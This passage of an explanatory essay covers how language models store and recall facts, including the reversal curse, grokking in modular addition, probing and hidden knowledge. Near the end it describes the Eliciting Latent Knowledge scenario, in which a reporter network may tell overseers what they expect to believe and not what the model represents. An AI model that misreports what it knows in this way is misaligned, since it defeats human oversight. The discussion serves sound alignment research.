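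Training explains much of this. Training on the text "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" makes the title more probable after the name, but doesn't make the name more probable after the title. The result resembles Stalnaker's telephone directory, in which it is easy to find a number from a name but slow to find a name from a number. A program with access to the model's probabilities could probably still find the director by computing how probable the description is after every name. If the program is allowed to run the model once per name, the reversed fact would then count as implicit knowledge under Hongler and colleagues' definition, though the model cannot state it.

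The effect also appeared, in a weaker form, with real facts. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it gave the right parent 79 per cent of the time. They then gave it the parent's name from each of the 1,573 pairs it had got right and asked for the child. It named the child at least once in ten attempts for only 33 per cent of the pairs. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son. This evidence is less direct, since nobody outside OpenAI knows in which orders the training text stated these facts, and GPT-4 may have learned to avoid questions about private individuals. Llama models that had not been trained to avoid such questions showed the same pattern.

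A model can also fail when the question keeps the original order. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences in a fixed order, giving the person's date and city of birth, university, subject, employer and place of work. The models learned to reproduce these almost perfectly. The researchers then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half the people and asked the same questions about the other half. Accuracy was 9.7 per cent when the models had seen one biography per person, and 96.6 per cent when they had seen five, in different wordings and with the sentences shuffled.

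To find out why, they trained *probes*, small classifiers that try to predict each fact from the network's activations as it reads a biography. When the model had seen only a single wording, a probe could predict the employer only about 2 per cent of the time until the model reached the word just before the employer's name, when the probe succeeded almost every time. The model had apparently linked the employer to everything that preceded it, as if a person born on 2 October 1996 who went to MIT must work for Meta. A question with only the person's name lacks that context. When the model had trained on the varied biographies, the probes could predict all six facts nearly perfectly as soon as it had read the name.

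Whether the single-wording models explicitly knew where these people worked depends on what counts as suitable prompting. They could state a person's workplace when given the first four sentences of the biography, but hardly ever when just asked where the person worked. They resemble a child who can recite the eleventh line of a poem only by starting from the first.

Repeating a fact in the same words can also make a model forget it faster. *Studying how models learn* (2025), from Ai2, the research institute that develops the open model Olmo, describes how Hoyeon Chang and colleagues inserted new facts into Olmo's training text at intervals. The model's confidence in a fact jumped after each appearance, then faded as it trained on other text. Exact repeats made the model memorise facts faster but also forget them faster, while paraphrases slowed the forgetting.

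### Reading a fact and training on it

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents with putting the same documents in its prompt. They scored the model's choices between possible answers by the probability it gave each one. Much of the material used nonsense words, as in "femp are more dangerous than glon", to prevent the model from relying on earlier training.

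On questions about Berglund and colleagues' celebrities, the model was almost perfect when the facts were in its prompt. After fine-tuning, it scored close to zero, which is worse than guessing among the four names given. It consistently chose names that had come at the end of training sentences, whatever the question. Prompting also did better than fine-tuning on syllogisms, such as concluding from "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon" that all troff are yomp.

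The exception was a more connected set of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects with nonsense names, where fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the surrounding facts give the model another way to reach the answer. If a model has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, it has some basis for linking eagles to birds without reversing anything.

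They then had the model read the training documents and write rephrasings, reversals and further inferences, and fine-tuned it on these as well. This closed most of the gap, and the fine-tuned model often did better than one with the documents in its prompt. As with a memo function, the model does the reasoning once, in advance, and answers later questions without repeating it.

### What the remedies do and don't repair

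The reversal curse has several remedies, all of which change what the model has to predict in training. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the words in reverse order but names left intact. These models did far better on reversed questions than models given ordinary training with the same amount of computation. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learns by filling gaps from the text on both sides, scored about 80 per cent on a reversal task where Llama scored zero. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

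A model that answers in both directions after such training may still hold two separate associations, one for each direction. Correcting one would then leave the other unchanged. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) continues research on how two-way training relates to the reversal curse.

General-purpose methods help less with reversed questions than training designed for reversal. Deductive closure training, with no special instructions about reversal, raised accuracy on reversed questions about parents and children from 2.2 to 48.3 per cent, but on names and descriptions it reached only 10.7 per cent in one direction and 15.7 per cent in the other. It also lowered accuracy on the parent questions in their original order from 95.3 to 87.9 per cent.

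The remedy for facts that appear in only one wording is to rewrite the text before training. Even shuffling each biography's six sentences five times, without rewording them, raised Allen-Zhu and Li's score from 9.7 to 70 per cent. Mixing questions and answers into the main training also helped, giving 86.6 per cent with only one biography per person. But once a model had learned the single wording, no amount of later fine-tuning on questions taught it to retrieve the facts. Varied biographies of some people improved the answers about others, so a model trained on the whole internet probably has less trouble with singly worded facts than these small models did.

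Inferences about a category that the training text mentions only once remain hard. For some categories, Lampinen and colleagues told the model only which larger category each belonged to, then tested everything that followed from that fact. Even with the documents in its prompt, the model improved very little. Models may also still fail to combine two new facts unless they write out the steps, as with Russ and Hay.

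### Testing a stored result

Most of these scores come from small or older models, and larger ones may do better. The failures still show that one correct answer is poor evidence that a model can use what it has stored. Suppose engineers work out from a plant's manual that valve 7 must be closed before pump 3 starts, and fine-tune a model on that conclusion. They can test the fine-tuned model with four kinds of question, and ask the original model the same questions in case it can guess the answers.

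1. *In reverse.* If the training sentence began with the valve, they should ask what has to happen before pump 3 starts.
2. *In new wording.* "I'm about to switch on pump 3. Should I shut anything first?" avoids the phrases that the model may have memorised as a sequence.
3. *As one step in a longer problem.* If valve 7 takes ten minutes to close and pump 3 has to start at nine, when is the latest that someone can begin closing it? The engineers should record whether the model gets to 8.50 only when it can write out its working.
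4. *After removing the source text.* They should ask in a new conversation, without the manual in the prompt and with no search tool. Otherwise the model may be reading the answer off the page. If the model then goes through further training on other material, they should ask again, because it may have forgotten.

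## Checking whether a network has learned a rule or a list of cases

The engineers' questions about valve 7 test how far a model's answers extend, but they can't show how the model produces those answers, because two different procedures may give the same answer to every question anyone asks. The philosopher W. V. Quine (1970) raised this problem about grammar in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*. He imagined two sets of rules that allow exactly the same English sentences, an old-fashioned set based on Latin and a streamlined one by the linguist Otto Jespersen. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the Latin-style rules and boys at another learn it from Jespersen's, but they all end up sounding alike.

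In Quine's terms, a rule *fits* behaviour if it describes the behaviour correctly. It *guides* behaviour if it is one of the behaviour's causes, which for Quine requires that the person know the rule and be able to state it. Both grammars fit the behaviour of all the boys, but each guides only half of them. Both also fit the behaviour of native speakers without guiding it, much as the law of falling bodies fits the motion of a falling stone.

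The linguist Noam Chomsky held that native speakers have one particular set of rules in mind, although they can't state it. Quine agreed that they must have some general habit of building sentences, since nobody could learn an infinite number of them one at a time. But he asked what evidence could favour one set of rules over another that allows the same sentences. Suppose one grammar divides a sentence ABC into AB and C, while another divides it into A and BC. Asking native speakers which division is right doesn't help, because the linguist has no test for what the question means. Quine thought linguists would need evidence beyond speakers' judgements about which sentences are acceptable, perhaps including which transformations or inferences speakers accept. Most philosophers think Chomsky answered him adequately, but King's *Quine and Chomsky* argues that he did not.

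### Fifteen rules or 125 pairs

The philosophers Gareth Evans and Martin Davies answered Quine by arguing that which set of rules someone follows depends on how the causes of her behaviour are organised. That organisation has observable effects when she learns, forgets or revises something.

In Davies's example, two people read aloud three-letter strings such as "cat" and "pim". There are five possible first letters, five middle vowels and five last letters, which make 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 strings. If each letter has one sound in each position, 15 rules fix the pronunciation of all 125. One reader uses these rules, and the other has memorised 125 pairs of a string and its sound. They read every string identically until one of them forgets something. If the first reader loses the rule for an initial "c", she has trouble with the 25 strings that start with "c". If the reader who memorised the pairs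 forgets how to say "cat", she can still read the other 124 strings.

Readers could also store larger chunks than single letters, and each arrangement would produce its own pattern of errors:

| What the reader stores | Number of items | What she misreads after losing one item |
|---|---|---|
| Single letters | 15 | 25 strings with that letter in that position |
| Whole strings | 125 | 1 string |
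| First two letters together, last letter alone | 30 | 5 strings with the same opening, or 25 with the same last letter |
| First letter alone, last two together | 30 | 25 strings with the same first letter, or 5 with the same ending |

One reader might divide "cat" into "ca" and "t", and another into "c" and "at". Quine thought this kind of difference needed a test. If a reader can no longer read "cat", "can" or "cap" but can still read "cot" and "bat", she probably stored "ca" as a unit, because losing "c" would also have stopped her from reading "cot", and losing "at" would have stopped her from reading "bat".

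Anyone who can alter a system's parts can use the same test. They can interfere with one supposed component, then check whether all 25 strings that depend on it change and the other 100 don't. The second check is necessary because a blow to the head that stops someone reading altogether also affects all 25. Damage is better evidence than instruction, because if the reader with the memorised list is told that an initial "c" now sounds like "s", they could go through the list and correct 25 entries.

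A simpler test, which doesn't require access to the system's parts, is to have the reader pronounce unseen strings. A reader with only a list can't pronounce a string that is missing from it. Success is therefore evidence against a pure list, but it doesn't meet Quine's objection, because the reader may be using any of several sets of rules.

### Davies's conditions and neural networks

Davies described a common cause of this kind as tacit knowledge of a rule. Budding sets out his three conditions for having it:

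1. *Semantic description.* The system's inputs and outputs must represent something, as letters represent sounds.
2. *Causal systematicity.* If several pairs of inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, one mechanism must help to produce all of them.
3. *Syntactic structure.* The inputs must share a property that brings this mechanism into play. Davies meant a physical property of the input, which need not have anything to do with grammar.

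The reader with 15 rules meets all three. Strings that start with "c" share a letter, which triggers the same rule every time.

Davies denied that a neural network could meet the third condition if it spreads each item over many units and uses each unit for many items. He relied on the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky's observation that such a network may represent "coffee" differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If the two patterns of activation share no exact property, they may set off different mechanisms. Davies's conditions then put the network in the same class as the reader with 125 memorised pairs. That classification seems too harsh if the network can also pronounce strings that were not in its training set.

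Budding proposes a weaker third condition, which requires only that inputs with similar meanings have similar representations. She argues that language models meet it because of their *embedding layer*, the first step of processing, which converts tokens into lists of numbers. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar numbers, so the model can recognise related inputs and process them in related ways.

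Similarity alone can't determine which mechanism handles an input. "Paris" and "Berlin" have similar embeddings because people write similar things about capital cities, but a model has to keep facts about them separate. However, language models may come closer to Davies's original condition than Budding allows. A typical embedding layer gives a token the same numbers wherever it appears, apart from any position information, and context changes them only in later layers. The two phrases about coffee therefore share an exact property at the input. This doesn't help with paraphrases with no words in common, such as "the Eiffel Tower" and "France's best-known iron landmark". Researchers have to examine the later layers to find out whether a model treats those alike.

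### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Budding's main evidence comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who studied an early language model called GPT-J. They first tried to find where the model stored facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They corrupted its activations until it no longer answered "Paris", then restored the original activations a few at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Much of the effect came from the middle layers' *multilayer perceptrons* (MLPs), components that process each token's activations separately.

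Meng and colleagues treated part of an MLP as a memory. Its weights form a matrix W, which turns a *key* k, the activations that stand for a subject, into a *value* v, which carries information about that subject. To move the tower to Rome, they took its key k\*, found a value v\* that led the model to answer "Rome", and changed the matrix to:

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)uᵀ, where uᵀk\* = 1

Multiplying the new matrix by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*) = v\*, the intended value. For any key with uᵀk = 0, the added term is zero, so the value stays the same. Meng and colleagues chose u so that the edit would disturb other keys as little as possible.

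After such an edit, the model usually also gave the new location when the prompt was paraphrased, and its answers about unrelated subjects mostly stayed the same. We would expect this if one component is a common cause of all the answers about the tower. Budding calls the evidence compelling but preliminary, because some edits didn't change the answers to paraphrased prompts or also changed answers about other facts.

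In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that edits in other layers worked about as well. Where restoring activations seemed to locate a fact was therefore a poor guide to where an edit would succeed. Budding accepts that the method may not find the right component, and suggests the model may spread a common cause over several layers. That would explain the result, but it makes her claim harder to test, since failure in any one layer would not count against it.

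Another difficulty would remain even if the location were right. Meng and colleagues inserted a new association, and an insertion can change many outputs in the same way even if they had no common cause before. Suppose the reader who memorised 125 pairs is given a note telling her to start every "c" string with an "s" sound. Her answers for all 25 "c" strings change together, although she had only a list until then. The successful edits do show that different wordings about the tower produce activations similar enough for one change to affect them all, which supports Budding's weakened third condition. They are weaker evidence for the second condition, that a single mechanism was already producing the answers. To show that, researchers need to remove something the network was using.

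### Addition on a circle

Researchers have checked this most thoroughly in small networks that learn modular addition. In addition modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, like hours on a clock, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs to add, so a network could in principle memorise them all.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer network of the same general type as a language model on 30 per cent of the pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the others. The network quickly learned the training pairs perfectly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. This delayed improvement, which Alethea Power and colleagues reported in 2022, is called *grokking*.

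Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds two numbers, a and b:

1. It places each number on a circle. At frequency k, the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network represents this angle by its cosine and sine.
2. It combines the two angles using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
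3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)). For the right answer, a + b − c is 0 or 113, which corresponds to a whole number of turns, so the cosine is 1. For any other answer it is smaller.
4. It does all this at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the results. The answer with the highest total gets the highest probability.

A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. When the network adds 100 and 50 modulo 113, the right answer, 37, scores 1 at frequency 14, but 45 scores 0.998, because the two answers are 8 apart and 8 steps at this frequency go 112/113 of the way round the circle. The other frequencies widen the gap. If all five had equal weight, 37 would score 5 and 45 only about 1.4.

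No one programmed the network to use trigonometry, so Nanda and colleagues needed evidence beyond the fact that a trigonometric description fits its behaviour. They found waves at a few frequencies throughout the weights and activations. Of the 512 units in the network's MLP, 433 closely followed a simple formula involving one frequency. When they replaced those units' activations with the formula's values, the network's loss rose by only 3 per cent and its accuracy did not change.

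Nanda and colleagues then removed parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's outputs made the loss much worse, but removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70 per cent. The output layer draws on ten patterns in the MLP's activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. When they blocked those ten, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

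This is much better evidence of a common cause than the Eiffel Tower edits, because the network was already using what the researchers removed. Unlike in Davies's reading example, no group of sums should remain unaffected, because each frequency contributes to all 12,769 sums. The comparison is instead with the frequencies that the researchers could remove without harm.

### When a network has both

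Nanda and colleagues also used the five frequencies to study how the network changed during training. They measured *excluded loss*, the loss on the training pairs after those frequencies are removed from the network's output. If this loss stays low, the network can answer from memory without the circular method. They also measured *restricted loss*, the loss when only the five frequencies remain, to see how well the circular method worked by itself.

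During the first 1,400 passes, the excluded loss fell along with the ordinary training loss, so the network was memorising. From then until about 9,400 passes, the ordinary losses on the training and test pairs barely changed, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The network still gave the same answers to the training questions, but it relied increasingly on the circular method. The loss on the test pairs dropped sharply only between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as the memorised answers faded.

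The likely cause is *weight decay*, a part of training that keeps shrinking the weights. The circular method needs smaller weights than memorising the answers does, so weight decay pushes the network towards it once it works. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks did not grok. With enough training pairs, performance on seen and unseen pairs improved together.

Someone who tested the network on unseen pairs after 8,000 passes would have concluded that it had only a list, although it had already learned much of the circular method. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a follow-up study, the memorised answers added noise that overwhelmed the general method. Failure on new cases is therefore weak evidence that a network has no rule. This network had both a rule and a list for much of its training, so it is more useful to ask how much each contributed to its answers.

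### Other routes to the same sum

Other networks learn modular addition differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that modest changes to a network's design could lead it to average the two numbers' positions on the circle and use the direction of the midpoint to find the answer. If the numbers are on nearly opposite sides, the midpoint is close to the centre and provides little information about the answer at that frequency, so the network has to rely on other frequencies.

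A network that uses midpoints and one that multiplies sines and cosines can both get every sum right, which makes them a real version of the boys at the two Danish schools. Researchers can still tell the networks apart without examining their internals, because the midpoint method gives less decisive scores to some pairs of numbers than to others. This is the kind of evidence Quine asked for, a difference in behaviour beyond the answers themselves.

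Extending the analysis to other tasks has been difficult. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) found grokking in networks that add as many as five numbers, but describes the theory of how they do it as incomplete. For other operations, there may be no known formula to look for in the weights. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) therefore tracks more general signs of progress. When a network learns addition, a few frequencies come to dominate, while when it learns multiplication, the weights shift towards either sines or cosines.

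Simplifying the weights doesn't seem to help. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) restricted weights to two or three possible values and found similar circular methods, but the added noise made them harder to analyse. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures apply to one task in small networks. They also could not predict when a network would grok.

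### How much a language model memorises

A large language model carries out too many tasks for anyone to take each one apart like this, so some researchers have tried to measure memorisation across a whole model. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), John Morris and colleagues trained models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn. A model can predict such sequences better than chance only by memorising them, which let the researchers estimate that a model can hold about 3.6 bits per weight, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. Models trained on ordinary text memorised individual passages until they approached this limit, then relied more on general patterns.

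A network's capacity can sometimes rule out a list. The small model described earlier learned to multiply nine-digit numbers, and the table of products would have been far too large for it to store. Capacity doesn't rule out a list for modular addition. Each answer is one of 113 numbers, which takes about 6.8 bits, so the whole table needs about 87,000 bits. Nanda and colleagues' network has roughly 226,000 weights. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could hold the table about nine times over, although the 3.6-bit figure comes from different models and is only a rough guide here. The evidence that the network used a rule therefore had to come from the experiments on its components. A model's total capacity also doesn't show whether any particular answer came from memory.

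In October 2025, Jack Merullo and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, published *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They tried to separate the weights used for memorised text from those used more generally. Their method relies on *curvature*, which describes how sharply the loss rises when the weights are nudged in a given direction. A direction that many texts depend on has high curvature on average, while one that matters for a single memorised passage may have high curvature for that passage but be nearly flat when averaged over many texts. When they removed the flat directions from models including one of Ai2's Olmo models, the models lost most of their ability to recite memorised passages. Their logical reasoning and their ability to answer questions from facts in the prompt largely survived, but they got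 worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts that weren't in the prompt.

The method cannot distinguish a memorised table from a rule with a narrow use, so it does not show that language models do arithmetic from a table. A circular method for adding numbers would matter only in the small share of texts that contain sums, so its directions could also look nearly flat on average. Merullo and colleagues suggest only that arithmetic and factual recall depend on specialised directions. Davies's test could distinguish a rule from a table. If removing one direction causes errors in every sum of a certain kind, including sums absent from the training text, but does not affect other sums, the model probably has a rule for that kind. It probably has a list if removing each direction affects only a few unrelated sums.

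## Finding knowledge inside a network that its answers leave out

Removing parts of a network can show what its answers depend on, but the activations may contain information that never appears in its answers. Researchers usually look for this information with probes, as Allen-Zhu and Li did to find out when a model had linked an invented person to an employer. But a probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with what the network knows, and researchers have to rule these out first.

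### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations distinguish true statements about cities from false ones.

1. She collects statements and labels each one true or false.
2. She runs the model on each statement and saves the activations at one layer and one token, often the last. These form a list of numbers, h.
3. She trains a small classifier to predict the label from h, while the model's own weights stay fixed.
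4. She tests the classifier on statements it was not trained on.

The simplest probe for a yes-or-no label is linear:

p(true) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

It multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability. With more than two labels, it computes a total for each label and converts the totals into probabilities that add up to 1.

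Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that a probe's score depends on the probe and its training examples as well as on the model. If the activations merely identify each word, a powerful probe can learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check for this. They trained probes to name parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so "dog" might always be labelled a preposition. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe could get them right only by memorising them. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

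| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one extra layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes predict parts of speech equally well, but the larger one can learn almost any labelling, so its success is much weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, still presents selectivity as a check on probes, but selectivity has limits. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that probes' accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when they read a network with random weights, so the control measures the activations as well as the probe. Belinkov writes that it is unclear how to apply selectivity to whole sentences, and most facts take a sentence to state. Researchers who probe for facts therefore rely more on other comparisons, such as testing the probe on unfamiliar subjects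 or training a classifier on the text alone.

A probe may also detect something that is only correlated with the property of interest. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes a test on representations that did not contain a certain concept. When the concept was unrelated to the network's main task, a probe for it scored about 50 per cent, which is chance. As the concept became more correlated with the task in the data, the probe's accuracy rose, although the representations still did not contain the concept.

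### Changing the activations

A network may not use all the information in its activations. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues trained networks on examples that all had the same value for some property, so the property was useless for the task. Probes could still predict it from the activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, and testing those hypotheses by intervening in the network.

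In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in Othello. The network received only lists of moves, never a picture of the board. Yet a probe could predict from the network's activations which squares held black or white discs, with an error rate of about 2 per cent. When the researchers altered the activations so that the probe's output for one square changed, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the new board, even if no legal game could have produced it. This is good evidence that the network used its record of the board to predict moves.

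The earlier linear probes had done badly, but Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found in 2023 that linear probes worked well if the labels were "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of "black" and "white". A probe can therefore fail because the researcher chose the wrong labels.

### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used probes to measure how much factual knowledge models leave out of their answers. They define knowing a fact as ranking correct answers above plausible incorrect ones. For a question q and a method S of scoring answers:

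K = (pairs in which S scores the correct answer higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

The full definition averages K over every way of phrasing the question. A model knows the fact perfectly if K = 1. Knowledge is *external* if S uses only the model's output probabilities, and *internal* if S can use its activations. The model has *hidden knowledge* of a set of facts if some internal method gives a significantly higher average K than every external one.

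One of their questions was which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. These are the scores from Google's Gemma 2 9B:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of giving it | Probability of "True" when asked to check it | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
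| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The probability of giving each answer ranks three pairs correctly, the probability of "True" ranks five, and the probe ranks all eight. By this definition, Gemma has perfect internal knowledge of the manufacturer. But the probe gives even "Volvo Buses" a probability below one half, so someone using it to judge the answers one at a time would reject all six.

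The full experiment tested three open models, with 7 to 9 billion weights, on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers took the model's most probable answer and sampled 1,000 more. Another language model marked the answers for correctness. The researchers trained the linear probe on separate questions, mostly ones the model could answer.

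The probe gave the highest K for every model and every kind of question. On average, its K was 40 per cent higher than that of the best external method. Ranking 70 per cent of pairs correctly instead of 50 per cent would be a gap of that size. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama.

For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer to the samples for these questions, and in 9 per cent of all questions the probe ranked it above every wrong answer. The figure was 7.2 per cent under stricter conditions, which also required the model to give the correct answer a probability below 0.01. Always taking the model's most probable next token got 21.2 per cent of the questions right. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised this to 23.7 per cent, and adding the missing correct answers to the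 choices raised it to 32.0 per cent.

In these extreme cases, the experimenters supplied the answer and the probe only picked it out, so the cases are evidence of recognition, as with Meno's slave and the diagonals. The probe may also have been detecting whether the model ever produces an answer, because the model had produced every wrong answer on the list but never the correct one. Researchers could test this by adding wrong names that the model also never produces. If the probe ranked those highly too, it would be detecting something other than the truth.

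### Knowledge behind a misplaced threshold

Several later studies found that much of what probes reveal is available without them. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, 1,200 logic problems, half of them with valid conclusions, and asked whether each conclusion followed from the premises. The model answered "YES" every time, so it scored 50 per cent. A linear probe, tested on forms of argument absent from its training, ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96 per cent of the time.

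The researchers then compared the scores that the model gave to "YES" and "NO" just before answering. "YES" always scored higher, but its lead was usually larger when the conclusion was valid. The lead ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones 89 per cent of the time. When the researchers counted the answer as "YES" only if the lead passed a single threshold, fitted on other forms of argument, accuracy rose from 50 to 81 per cent. Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, with 81.4 per cent accuracy. In a model with 8 billion weights, the probe was better than the lead by less than one percentage point.

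Villuri and colleagues conclude that most such knowledge is "mis-thresholded" rather than hidden. A misplaced threshold can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues measured, because K depends only on how answers rank, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking. But the finding does show that anyone claiming to have found hidden knowledge should first compare the probe with the output probabilities.

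The researchers also checked what a probe finds when the model has no answer. They described an ant's moves on a grid and proposed a final position. On paths of four to six moves, the probe found almost nothing, scoring 58 per cent where chance is 50. On paths of two or three moves, it scored 70 per cent, against 59 for the model's output. Probes don't always find a hidden answer, and the gap between probe and output can be larger when a model has only partly worked the answer out. The models were small and the problems artificial, and the researchers did not alter the activations to test whether the answers would change.

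When a model writes its own answers, surface features such as length are a plausible explanation for a probe's success at identifying the correct ones. Villuri and colleagues asked models to write conclusions and found that, for a 4-billion-weight model, a classifier using ten visible features, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness better than the probes did. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result. On 39 questions with both right and wrong sampled answers, a probe picked a right answer 34 times, and a selector using only features such as length did so 35 times. The short names in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment offer fewer such clues, but it would still be useful to compare the probe with a classifier given only the names.

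### Missing facts and failed recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separated facts that a model lacks from facts that it fails to recall, without looking inside the model. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, for example, that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. They count a fact as *encoded* if the model usually supplies it when given the passage that precedes it, either by continuing the text or by answering a question at the end. They count it as *known* only if the model usually answers each of four questions correctly. For the Oasis fact, two questions ask where Oasis played their first gig, and two ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

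Across 13 models, size mainly affected encoding. The share of facts that Google's Gemma 3 had neither encoded nor knew fell from 85 per cent with 1 billion weights to 23 per cent with 27 billion. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98 per cent, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third without a chain of thought, and 11 to 12 per cent with one. Recall was worst for facts from rarely visited pages. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5 per cent of these facts and 99.5 per cent of those from popular pages. But of the facts it had encoded, it could directly recall 63.3 per cent of the rare ones and 84.6 per cent of the popular ones.

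Writing out their reasoning helped models designed to do so recall 40 to 65 per cent of the encoded facts they had otherwise failed to recall, but at most about 20 per cent of the facts they had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model retrieve what it has stored, since these facts don't need several steps of inference. Reversed questions were also no harder than direct ones when the model could choose from a list. This suggests that the reversal curse in large models is often a failure of recall, though it doesn't overturn Berglund and colleagues' finding that, for invented celebrities, a reversed question made the correct name no more probable than a random one.

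The opening passage gives the model about a hundred words of context that a question alone would not, so some completions may be good guesses. The researchers tried to exclude guessable facts and did not allow a chain of thought in this part of the test. If giving the model the original passage counts as suitable prompting, nearly all these facts are explicit knowledge. In their extreme cases, by contrast, Gekhman and colleagues found no prompt that led the model to produce the answer. But their models were smaller and they asked each question in only one wording, so a better prompt might have worked.

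### When nobody can check the answer

All of these experiments use questions that the researchers can answer. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center asked what to do when the model knows something that people can't check. They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One network, the *predictor*, forecasts what the security camera will show if the system takes certain actions. If a thief put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the predictor might forecast normal-looking footage while representing the theft internally, because it needs to track what happens in the vault.

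The owners train a second network, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's activations. They use examples in which they are confident of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well in training:

- A *direct translator* finds out what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into words.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the footage, and gives that as its answer.

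The two agree whenever people are right, which includes every correctly labelled example. They disagree when the camera footage misleads people, and the owners can't tell when that happens. A linear probe trained on people's labels is a very simple reporter, and it has the same problem. It may follow what people generally believe, and its training score wouldn't show this.

Christiano and colleagues tested proposed solutions by looking for a case in which each would fail. Better-equipped labellers could catch more tampering, but a reporter might learn to predict their conclusions and would then fail when they couldn't detect the tampering. Training could favour simpler reporters, but this assumes that translating is simpler than simulating a person, which may be false if the predictor's concepts are very unlike ours. The Center offered prizes for proposals in 2022 and made 32 awards from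 197 entries, but found no complete solution.

### Looking for consistency instead of labels

A method that uses no labels might avoid copying people's mistakes. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed one such method, *contrast-consistent search*, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

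1. For each yes-or-no question, the researchers write one text that ends with "Yes", x⁺, and another that ends with "No", x⁻.
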